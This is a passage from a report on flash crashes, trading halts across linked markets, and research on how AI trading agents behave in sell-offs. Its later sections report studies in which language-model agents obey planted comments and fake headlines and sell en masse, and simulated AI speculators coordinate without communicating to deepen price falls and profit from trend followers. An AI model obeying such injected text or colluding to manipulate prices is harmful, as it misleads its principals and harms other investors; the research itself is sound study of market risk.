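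Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present evidence in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that arbitrage failed in 2010. According to a summary of their work in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018), arbitrage between markets weakened and then broke down completely in the minutes before the crash. A large seller could then rely only on buyers in the market where it was trading, which made the sale extremely expensive. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

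This order of events is suggestive, as Menkveld and Yueshen say of their evidence. A thinning order book could both discourage arbitrage and cause a crash, in which case the broken link would be a symptom of the thinning. But the finding weakens Lee, Cheng and Koh's complaint that the E-Mini's five-second pause cut futures off from shares, because if arbitrage had broken down before the pause, the two markets were already much less closely linked.

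### The New York slowdown in 2010

The New York Stock Exchange's safeguard in 2010 was the liquidity replenishment point. When a share moved too far too quickly, the exchange paused automatic trading in it so that more bids or offers could arrive. Other exchanges had no equivalent rule and could keep trading the share.

Suppose investors are bidding near $50 for 3,000 shares in New York and 500 in other markets, where the next bid is at $45. A market order to sell 2,000 shares would normally trade near $50. If New York has slowed down, a broker that wants an immediate sale sells 500 shares near $50 and 1,500 at $45 in the other markets. The New York bids go unused, and the customer receives about $7,500 less.

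According to CFTC and SEC staff, some people thought the rule had reduced the number of available buyers, because brokers sent orders to other venues instead of waiting. Others thought it had given New York time to gather bids that absorbed some of the selling. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) took the first view and pointed out that the combined market share of the New York exchange and Nasdaq had fallen from 75% to about 50% in five years. A slowdown on one exchange diverts more orders when more of the trading happens elsewhere.

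Both readings can be right, but for different orders. Sellers who waited in New York may have got a better price, while those whose brokers sent orders to other markets may have done worse. The New York exchange had no trades to cancel that evening.

The slowdown can't explain the worst of the crash, though. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were ETFs, and almost all ETFs had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange. Shortly before 2:40 pm, two other exchanges stopped sending orders to Arca under a "self-help" rule, which let them bypass an exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. CFTC and SEC staff suspected that this cut ETF sellers off from some of their buyers.

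A pause under the price-band rules introduced since the crash applies to trades on every American exchange and to off-exchange trades, so a broker can no longer avoid it by sending the order to another American venue.

### How lost liquidity spreads through prices

Markets are also linked by information. A firm that makes a market in an ETF may look at the E-Mini hundreds of times a second to decide what to bid. Cespa and Foucault (2014), in *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes*, model two assets, each with its own specialist market makers, who learn from the other asset's price:

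1. A shock makes asset A less liquid, so ordinary orders move its price further.
2. A's price now reflects more noise and less news, and the market makers in asset B learn less from it.
3. They become less certain what B is worth and demand a larger discount to buy it, so B becomes less liquid too.
4. B's price also becomes less informative, which makes the market makers in A more cautious, and the loop starts again.

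In a simplified model of two markets, A and B, a stronger link makes a shock raise trading costs more in both. Suppose a shock adds one cent to the cost of trading A, and every extra cent in either market adds a fixed fraction of a cent, f, in the other. The cost of trading A then rises by a total of 1 ÷ (1 − f²) cents, and the cost of trading B rises by f times that amount.

| Fraction passed on | Final rise in A | Final rise in B |
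|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 cents | 0.21 cents |
| 0.5 | 1.33 cents | 0.67 cents |
| 0.9 | 5.26 cents | 4.74 cents |

The full model can have more than one equilibrium, so the same two markets could settle into either a liquid or an illiquid state, and a small shock might move them from one to the other.

When A pauses, the market makers in B temporarily lose its price. How much this matters depends on how useful the price was to them. The E-Mini's order book was almost empty when it paused in 2010, so its last few prices were a poor guide to the value of American companies, and losing them for five seconds did little harm. A pause can also reverse the loop. If A's order book refills, its price becomes more informative again and market makers in B can bid with more confidence.

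### The opening on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American markets opened at different times, which left many ETFs without a reliable guide to their value. An SEC staff note, reproduced in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, gives the timing. The E-Mini fell to its overnight limit, 5% below Friday's close, and paused from 9:25 to 9:30. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened at 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange, which opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Other venues were already trading those shares.

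Late openings make it hard to value an ETF. Suppose the stocks that make up half of a fund's value have opened 8% lower, and the rest have not opened, so their latest prices are Friday's. A simple calculation puts the fund's value 4% below Friday's. If the unopened stocks are also worth 8% less, an ETF trading 6% down looks cheap when it is actually expensive.

The official S&P 500 index used prices only from each company's main exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for any stock that had not yet opened there. The index never fell more than 5.2% that day, while SPY fell 7.8% and the live value of the shares SPY holds fell 8%. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 7% fall in the official index, so it did not trigger. If the index had used live prices, the breaker probably would have stopped all share trading a few minutes after the opening.

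Trading in individual securities did pause, repeatedly for many of them. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 ETFs and similar products. One of the worst-hit funds was RSP, which holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts. FactSet found that it traded below $50, although its holdings were never worth less than about $71 a share.

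An arbitrageur could in principle have bought RSP at $50 and sold short the fund's underlying stocks for $71. But trading in the ETF might pause just after the purchase, and many of the stocks had not opened. A rule limiting short sales had also taken effect in more than 2,000 securities, including companies that made up over 37% of the S&P 500's value. It generally required short sellers to get more than the best bid, so an arbitrageur had to wait for a buyer willing to pay the asking price. Arbitrageurs could sell E-Mini futures from 9:30, but these are an imperfect hedge for a fund that gives small companies the same weight as Apple.

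The pauses seem to have slowed the recovery. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. A five-minute pause during a rebound keeps people from selling at a bad price, but it also keeps out the buyers who are correcting that price.

The late openings and repeated pauses do not fully explain the disruption. QQQ, an ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100, also swung wildly, although InvestmentNews reported that all of its Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that the quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. ETFs that lost the most market depth were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the least. So heavy selling and missing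 bids mattered, as they had in 2010.

The strongest predictor of whether an ETF paused was how closely it normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter of ETFs that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. Investors who wanted to cut their exposure to the whole market quickly would have sold those funds first, and high-frequency firms, which can withdraw quickly, are especially active in them. Gerig and Murphy also used four characteristics to separate 20 very similar ETFs perfectly into those that paused and those that didn't, but four characteristics can easily fit a group that small.

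American exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen. Since 2017, other venues have had to wait for a share's main exchange to reopen it before trading it again, which gives traders one auction price to start from.

### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Currency trading has no main exchange to wait for. Banks and trading firms deal with one another and with clients on many platforms, and much of the trading is private. Currency futures trade at CME, which has its own automatic pauses.

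Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in eight seconds. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, which quotes the BIS report at length, says that about £252 million changed hands on the Reuters platform in that time, and that the spread between bids and offers barely changed until a few seconds later. By 00:07:17, Noss and colleagues found, there were almost no orders to buy. Bids returned after about half a minute, disappeared again shortly after 00:09, and began to build up properly at about 00:09:30. The pound fell about 9% in total, then recovered most of the loss.

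The BIS working group found that the selling, which included hedging by options traders and stop-loss orders, had helped to trigger an automatic halt in sterling futures and exhaust liquidity on the main platform for immediate currency trades. The group said both events "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues". This is the feedback loop in Cespa and Foucault's model, with the trading halt as one of the shocks.

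The pause was a response to the fall, so it can't have started it. How much of the later damage it caused is uncertain. Firms may also have stopped bidding because the staff on duty at that hour had lower risk limits and less experience with the trading programs.

Schroeder and colleagues tested Cespa and Foucault's model using British regulators' records of private currency derivatives traded that same night. Nearly all were forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies later at a price set today. The cost of buying and then selling back rose to about 60 times its normal level, and dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of normal. Dealers trade with each other to pass on risks they take from clients, and these trades fell from 61% of transactions to 2%. Dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades.

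The study found that returns, volatility and liquidity in the forwards helped to predict those in the spot currency market, and vice versa. The model implies this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that illiquidity spread between the markets, because both may have been reacting to the same selling at slightly different speeds. Another possible explanation is that trading between dealers collapsed, and dealers withdrew because they had nowhere to pass on their risks. Schroeder and colleagues found support for both explanations, but none for the idea that dealers feared better-informed clients.

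Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms stepped in as buyers, but at less competitive prices. They took part in 98% of trading by value during the crash, compared with 35% normally.

In BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that systemically important institutions had suffered no material losses and that the effects on other markets were very limited. Sterling futures, forwards and spot trades were linked closely enough that all three lost liquidity, but at midnight their links to shares and bonds were too weak to spread the disruption.

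### An outage on a quiet day

The effects of a pause that follows a price fall are hard to isolate, because the fall itself also drives away market makers. On 28 November 2025, the day after Thanksgiving, when little else was happening, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago closed CME's futures markets for about 11 hours. It also shut EBS, a major CME-owned platform for immediate currency trades.

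In *How resilient are decentralised markets?*, Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026) of the Swiss National Bank used the CME outage as a natural experiment. Currency trading continued on other platforms and with banks, but it became considerably more expensive, mainly because futures prices were missing. *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the euro-dollar spread grew to eight times its usual width, and nearly 30-fold at trading firms other than banks. Another Risk.net article, *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*, reports that at least one such firm withdrew its prices altogether.

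*CME outage sparks FX soul search* reports that futures make up only about 2% of the trading in immediate currency deals and simple forwards. The futures market could still matter so much because it is public, continuous and the same for everyone, which makes it a convenient source of prices. In Perrow's terms, traders had plenty of substitutes for it as a place to trade but few as a source of prices.

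The Full FX's *The Last Look…* treats the episode as a data problem and doubts that liquidity was short, since other platforms took over the business. That is fair for a quiet holiday morning, when few people needed to trade in a hurry, but the same loss of data during a crash could be far more damaging. The outage also affected other markets. Finance Magnates' *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* reports that gold spreads briefly widened more than 20-fold and that trading in US government bonds thinned.

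The result is the best available support for Cespa and Foucault's mechanism, but it doesn't separate the effect of losing price information from the effect of losing a place to hedge. Market makers lost both, and either loss would lead them to widen their spreads.

### Shares that trade around the clock

American pause rules were developed for a stock market open from 9:30 to 4:00, but trading is spreading well beyond those hours. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, the first American stock exchange allowed to operate 23 hours a day, and in March 2025 Nasdaq announced plans to offer trading around the clock on weekdays. Weekend news is one reason for the demand for longer hours. FX Markets (2026) reported that currency traders were moving into Sunday-night hours in Asia because they feared that prices would jump after weekend announcements by President Trump.

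Overnight markets are thinner than daytime markets and have different safeguards. The price bands for single shares and the market-wide circuit breaker were written for regular hours. On 5 August 2024, during a global sell-off, the overnight venue Blue Ocean stopped trading when its systems were overloaded. It also cancelled trades, which affected tens of thousands of South Korean investors, who had to wait for another venue to open to sell.

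Tokenised shares add venues outside the American exchanges. In mid-2025 the crypto exchange Kraken and the broker Robinhood began offering customers outside the United States tokens that track American shares. Some tokens are backed by real shares, while others are only a contract with the company that sells them. In May 2026 Breeden said that the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator had made further commitments to tokenised markets.

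Whether a pause in a share also stops trading in a token tied to it depends on where the token trades. Nasdaq's September 2025 proposal would put tokenised and ordinary shares in the same order book, so a pause would stop both. A token on an offshore crypto exchange can keep trading while the share is paused. In July 2025 a token tied to Amazon shares briefly traded at more than 100 times the share's previous close, in a market with very few sellers, and Amazon's share price was unaffected.

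Crypto exchanges also offer perpetual futures on ordinary assets. In October 2025 Hyperliquid began letting outside developers create such contracts, and soon its users could bet on American share indexes and individual companies at any hour, with borrowed money. The exchange needs a price for the underlying asset to determine whose losses have used up their deposit. When a share isn't trading, the exchange has to keep using the last price or rely partly on trades on its own market, where there may be few orders.

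### Whose pause would bind

No single rule stops everything that tracks the American stock market. The table shows how far the main safeguards reach.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What can keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in a single share | That share on all American exchanges and off-exchange venues | ETFs that hold it, index futures, offshore tokens and perpetual futures |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | American shares, ETFs, share options and index futures | Foreign markets, currencies, crypto exchanges |
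| Short pause in the E-Mini | E-Mini futures | Shares and ETFs |
| Halt on a crypto exchange | Trading on that exchange | Everything else |

The market-wide circuit breaker is the most fully coordinated halt. CME stops its stock-index futures when the stock market stops, so traders cannot move their selling to futures. But stock trading doesn't stop when futures reach their own price limit. On several nights in March 2020, the E-Mini fell to its 5% overnight limit while SPY continued to fall in early trading, so traders watched SPY for the price. The limit capped the measured fall in futures but did not change what investors thought shares were worth.

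A future daytime pause could shift traders' attention offshore in the same way. Suppose a large company's shares pause for five minutes after a 5% fall, and a perpetual future on them falls another 3% on a crypto exchange. Traders who put down 5% of the value of their positions have already lost their whole deposit, so the exchange liquidates their positions, which pushes the price down further. Market makers who bought from them hedge by selling index futures at once or the shares when they reopen. Some of the selling that the pause was meant to hold back therefore still reaches American markets.

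The damage would depend less on the size of the offshore market than on who uses its prices. The bitcoin price on Kraken's Canadian-dollar market once fell about 70% below the price elsewhere, but other markets did not follow because traders had better prices to use. Currency futures are also a small market, but losing their prices for a morning disrupted trading in the world's main currencies. An offshore share contract is probably closer to the Kraken case while New York is open, but during a pause or at the weekend it may provide the only live price.

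Regulators could try to extend pauses to more venues, but the SEC has little power over a foreign exchange that does not serve Americans, and even less over software that nobody clearly operates. Pausing every linked market at once would prevent sellers from moving to another market, but it would also remove the alternatives that kept currencies trading in November 2025. Anyone who urgently needed to hedge would have nowhere to do it, and would have more reason to sell before the pause began.

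An exchange can reduce the problem without halting other markets by publishing a provisional price during a pause, based on the orders waiting for the reopening auction. Market makers in linked markets could then refer to that price as well as the offshore contract's. The provisional price is less reliable than the price of an actual trade because traders can cancel their orders until the auction takes place. In a five-second pause, hardly anyone could use it without a computer program.

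## Whether AI trading agents would buy into a sudden fall

The recoveries of 2010 and 2014 needed traders willing to trade against the price move. In the E-Mini, most of the buying came from accounts that probably belonged to longer-term institutional investors. If AI trading agents come to manage much of that money, a future recovery will depend on whether the agents buy. An agent has to judge that the price is too low, and its risk limits have to allow it to buy. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly test the judgement, and several have found it better than people's, but simulations that add risk limits have produced more worrying results.

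### Following private information instead of the crowd

Herding means setting aside one's own information to copy other traders, for example by selling because everyone else is selling. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models do this. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The experiment works like this:

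1. An asset starts at a price of 50. Its true value is either 0 or 100, with equal chances.
2. Each trader receives a private signal about the value, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier trades.
3. Each trader decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A computer picks one trader and carries out that decision.
4. A simulated market maker adjusts the price, and the next period begins.

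In one version, the market maker knows that the value has moved to 0 or 100, and traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, it thinks there is an 85% chance that the value is still 50. It therefore adjusts the price too slowly, and copying earlier traders can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revised *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give this breakdown of the decisions:

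| Decision | Professionals, informed market maker | AI agents, informed market maker | Professionals, unsure market maker | AI agents, unsure market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
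| Part of the row above that copied the crowd (estimated for professionals) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |

Whenever the models ignored their signals and traded anyway, they traded against the crowd. In one session, after a run of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, two agents chose to buy regardless of the signal they received. One reasoned that even with a bad signal, the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value was 30.

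A buyer like that would help in a flash crash, but the reasoning was wrong. The earlier sales were evidence that other traders had received bad signals, so an agent with a bad signal of its own should have valued the asset at about 7, less than half its price. An agent that ignores other people's selling would have been useful on 6 May 2010, when much of the selling was not based on news about the companies. But it would have lost money on many of the French falls of 2013, in which the sellers were at least partly right.

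A firm whose agents lost money this way would probably change their instructions. Hansen and Lee tested a similar change by telling the models when copying the crowd was the profitable choice. With the unsure market maker, the agents then herded in 47% of their decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units. In longer simulations based on these decisions, prices usually reached the true value sooner, but in a few runs, early wrong signals started herding that drove the price far from the true value.

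The models also had trouble with unfamiliar labels. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed their signals almost perfectly. When the colours were reversed, a quarter of all decisions were the opposite of what the signal implied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all these errors, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed well. Models that show sound judgement on an ordinary day may therefore not do so when shares trade at one cent and the data look broken, though newer models may be less prone to such mistakes.

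Each agent in the experiment drew its own signal, so one agent's bad luck tended to offset another's good luck. This effect would be much weaker if the agents all read the same news.

### Markets made up of language models

In another well-known experiment, people trade a share whose value they can work out exactly, yet they still tend to produce a bubble followed by a crash. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) gave the same task to language models. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

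Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 human markets. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated from their mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
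| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then rose |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Even the worst model stayed far closer to the right price than people did. When all six models traded in one market, two of three runs stayed near 14 and the third produced a smaller bubble than people typically create.

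The Gemini markets give the least reason to expect that AI agents would buy into a flash crash. The agents let the price stay well below 14 for a while, even though they knew they could eventually get 14 for every share. Traders in a real crash aren't told what a share is worth. The copies of Gemini also varied less in their strategies than human traders do, so when one agent missed a bargain, many of the others probably missed it too.

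### When every agent reads the same bad news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a market where the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They mixed language-model agents with traders that acted at random. The agents could see an estimate of the true value, and the more agents there were, the more closely the price followed it.

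The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. In markets made up only of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. After the true value jumped, the asset was cheap, but many agents believed the comments and sold it. Every trade had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were harmless, but with the misleading comments the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

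The comments gave the agents instructions as well as false information, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. The agents also had no outside source to consult. Traders found out within minutes that the 2013 tweet about the White House was false, and an AI agent with access to several news services might do the same.

Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that newer models can be fooled just as easily. Versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 all sold an entire holding after one fake headline. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

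Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with agents that copied these models' decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and the orders arrived at about the same time. Even without false news, 400 agents using a model that sold as prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

None of the 300 fake-headline runs triggered the US trading pause for individual stocks. Automatic halts and hard loss limits that did not depend on the model's decisions removed both effects. The figure of 400 agents is a poor guide to real markets, because their effect depends on how much everyone else is trading.

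### Agents that learn from their losses

Some AI agents learn by trial and error rather than using a language model. They keep a running score for each possible action and usually choose the one with the highest score. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with agents that use Q-learning, a simple method of this kind.

The agents could withdraw their money from a fund early or stay invested. Staying was less attractive if the fund's investments were weak or many others were leaving. When the researchers added a risk that the investments would default, the Q-learning agents left too readily, even when staying would have paid better on average. The paper calls this the hot stove effect, because someone burned by a hot stove may avoid even a cold one.

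Suppose staying earns $10 nine times out of ten and loses $50 the other time, for an average gain of $4, while leaving always earns $2. An agent has correctly learned a score of 4 for staying, and after each result it moves that score a tenth of the way towards what it just earned. A single $50 loss cuts the score to −1.4, below the 2 it would earn by leaving, so the agent now usually leaves. It would take four $10 gains in a row to bring the score back above 2, but the agent can only earn those by staying, which it now rarely does.

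The language models worked out the average return and were largely unaffected by default risk. They had trouble when staying made sense only if others stayed. Agents guessed differently about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. A small private signal about the fund's investments made their decisions more consistent.

Leaving a fund is a different decision from buying a falling share, but the hot stove effect could influence both. A Q-learning agent that lost money buying during one fall might not buy during the next, even if most such falls reversed.

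### Speculators that exploit trend followers

An agent that expects a fall to reverse may also wait to buy, or help to deepen the fall. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this possibility in a model market with trend followers, arbitrageurs who can trade only a limited amount, and a few well-informed speculators. The AI speculators learn by trial and error and plan ahead by predicting how their trades will affect later prices. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* summarises this work.

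In a simplified example, several speculators sell shares worth $50 each at an average price of $49. Trend followers see the price falling and sell too, pushing it down to $44. The speculators buy their shares back at an average of $45, making $4 a share, and the price then recovers. The plan could fail if one speculator bought back before the others.

Luohan Academy reports that the simulated speculators learned to coordinate without communicating, using rules tied to price movements. The strategy emerged when trend following was strong. In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) shows speculators using the same strategy to create a bubble by buying together, then causing a sharp reversal when they sell.

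Such agents would buy into a sudden fall, but only after making it larger and taking money from the sellers. They would go further than the liquidity providers studied by Brogaard, Sokolov and Zhang, who waited for bargains. The result depends on there being only a few large speculators, since competition from many others would make this strategy harder to sustain.

### Sharing a model, a signal or a risk limit

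AI agents can trade alike for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Agents that share a model process information in the same way. Even different models can be surprisingly similar. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that simply responded to the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts, which include each model's mistakes, moved together. If *v* is the variance of that part for one model and *r* is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of *n* models is:

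variance = *r* × *v* + (1 − *r*) × *v* ÷ *n*

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below about 0.010. The correlation was higher among more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The experiment covered only seven models, so the evidence is only suggestive, but using models from different companies may add less variety than it seems to.

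Agents built quite differently can still reach the same conclusion if they read the same headline or price feed. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that prices respond to trades, so two funds with unrelated software pose a common risk if both sell the same shares after a loss.

Agents that share a risk limit may have to sell at the same time even if they disagree about everything else. A common limit is a volatility target, under which an agent holds fewer shares when prices have been moving more. The maximum fraction of its portfolio that it can hold in shares is the target volatility divided by the recent volatility, capped at 100%.

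Suppose three agents each hold $100 million of shares. One prefers banks, another technology companies and the third energy companies, but all have a volatility target of 12%. If the volatility of each portfolio rises from 12% to 18%, each agent must sell a third of its shares. Together they sell $100 million, even if all three rate their shares as bargains. If their targets were instead 12%, 16% and 20%, they would sell about $33 million, $11 million and nothing, and the third agent would still be free to buy.

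An agent that has reached its risk limit cannot buy, however accurate its forecast. Its selling can also raise volatility, which tightens the limit again, much as a margin spiral forces borrowers to sell more. The trading firms that switched off their programs in 2010 faced a similar problem, but their staff could decide when to restart.

### A simulation of AI-managed portfolios

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage small investors' portfolios. It uses the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and adds the effect of the agents' own trading on prices. Each agent forms a view, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Several features can make the agents sell at the same time:

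- Half of them have a volatility target.
- Three in ten halve their holdings if the client's portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak.
- Clients are more likely to consult their agents after large market moves, so more agents reconsider their portfolios at once.

Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' trading pushed the whole market down over five days by 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were about one and a half to two times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed portfolios once a month.

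The agents' views were very much alike. Kohli calculates how many fully independent investors would show as much variety:

effective number = 1 ÷ {(1 − *p*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*]}

Here *p* is the share of variation in views that is specific to the client, which Kohli sets at 0.4. The share of the remaining variation that is common to all models is *c*, which is 0.48. *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider, which is 0.66 for today's chatbots because one company has about 80% of the usage. With these values, even millions of clients are equivalent to only about two independent investors. If no two agents shared a provider, the number would still be only 3.5.

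But market-wide falls were no larger when more agents used the same provider. When an agent changed its opinion, it usually sold one share and bought another. If thousands of agents switched from the same bank to the same retailer, the bank's shares dropped and the retailer's rose, while the index hardly moved. Sharing a model caused crowding in single shares, but the risk limits and the burst of activity after large moves caused the market-wide selling.

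A shared mistake about the whole market was an exception. When Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% if it served 10%. When every provider's agents were too pessimistic, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there were few providers or many.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation

Kohli tested several changes in a market where agents managed 5% of all shares. The table shows how each one affected the size of the severe five-day falls.

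| Change | Effect on severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | About 0% |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| A large amount of random variation in agents' views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' combined trading on very busy days | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk limits | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The best remedy depended on the kind of limit. When all agents had volatility targets, varying the limits reduced severe falls by 65%, while spreading out the trades reduced them by 19%. When all agents cut their holdings after a loss, spreading out the trades reduced severe falls by 34%, and varying the limits made no clear difference.

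Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. In 2020, when these shares fell 39.7%, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedies. In 2008 they made the final fall 1.5 points smaller. They had sold early in that slower decline and bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its low.

These figures depend heavily on an assumption about liquidity. In the main model, each extra dollar of selling moves the price less than the one before it, so waves of selling fade. When an order book is emptying, each extra dollar can move the price more, as happened in the E-Mini just before the 2010 pause. When Kohli assumed that every dollar moved the price equally and that all agents had risk limits, raising the agents' share of the market from 5% to 20% increased severe falls from about 3% to more than 10%.

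The finding that provider diversity does not help is also less general than it looks. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli took the value of *c* from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence on how alike models are. The simulation moves in steps of a day, so it is more informative about a sell-off like that of March 2020 than about a crash lasting minutes. Other investors appear only as a formula for how much prices move and how quickly they return, so the simulation can suggest how much AI agents might sell, but not whether anyone would buy.

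Wang and Saxena's finding that hard loss limits prevented crashes does not necessarily conflict with Kohli's, because loss limits can work in different ways. A limit that restricts how much an agent may trade will slow the selling, but one that makes the agent sell after a loss adds to it.

### What laboratory markets leave out

Researchers can isolate one kind of behaviour well in a laboratory market, because they know the asset's true value and can rerun the market with one thing changed. Laboratory results are a much poorer guide to how large or how common real crashes would be.

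Many of the models in these studies are out of date. Hansen and Lee used four models released in 2024 or early 2025, and Henning and colleagues used some that were even older. Newer models may be better at recognising a bargain. But if Ross and colleagues are right that more capable models act more alike, newer models may also be more likely to miss the same bargain. The old results therefore do not show whether the risk has risen or fallen.

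The markets were also tiny, with 20 to 24 agents trading one stock, and Henning and colleagues ran each kind of market only three times. One of the three mixed markets had a bubble, which is almost no evidence of how often mixed markets would have them.

A more serious problem is that most of these experiments leave out the step in which liquidity disappears. Hansen and Lee's market maker always trades at the current price, and Ross and colleagues' market maker keeps its bid and offer 0.5% apart whatever happens. Because neither market maker can leave, these two experiments don't test whether anyone would return after liquidity disappears.

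*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates a market of 100 traders, including a group that buys after deep falls. Each market maker has its own volatility threshold and cancels its orders when volatility passes it. The simulation can show how much this withdrawal deepens a fall, but not whether real AI agents would choose to buy, because its buyers follow a rule the researchers gave them.

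The experiments by Hansen and Lee and by Henning and colleagues also leave out margin, so no lender can demand more money or sell a trader's holdings. An agent that buys at 15.52 and sees the price fall to 7 can wait to find out what the asset is worth. A real fund that had borrowed to buy might have to sell before then. These experiments therefore probably make buying into a fall look easier than it would be in a real market.

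In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a larger test, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. They will study how the models respond to information and constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results since. Because the project concerns how managers divide money among investments, it may reveal more about whether AI agents would sell together than about whether they would bid during the few minutes of a flash crash.

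## Whether safeguards could contain AI agents at their speed

Financial firms already use AI agents widely, but few let them trade without a person's approval, so nobody has yet seen how today's safeguards would perform in a market full of them. Opinions differ on whether controls designed for ordinary trading programs would also work on AI agents.

### What AI agents do in finance today

The most detailed figures come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Firms could give more than one answer.

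| What the firm lets agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades or planned to within a year. The figures are self-reported and count each firm equally, so they are a poor measure of how much money the agents control. Two large trading firms could affect a market more than 50 small insurers.

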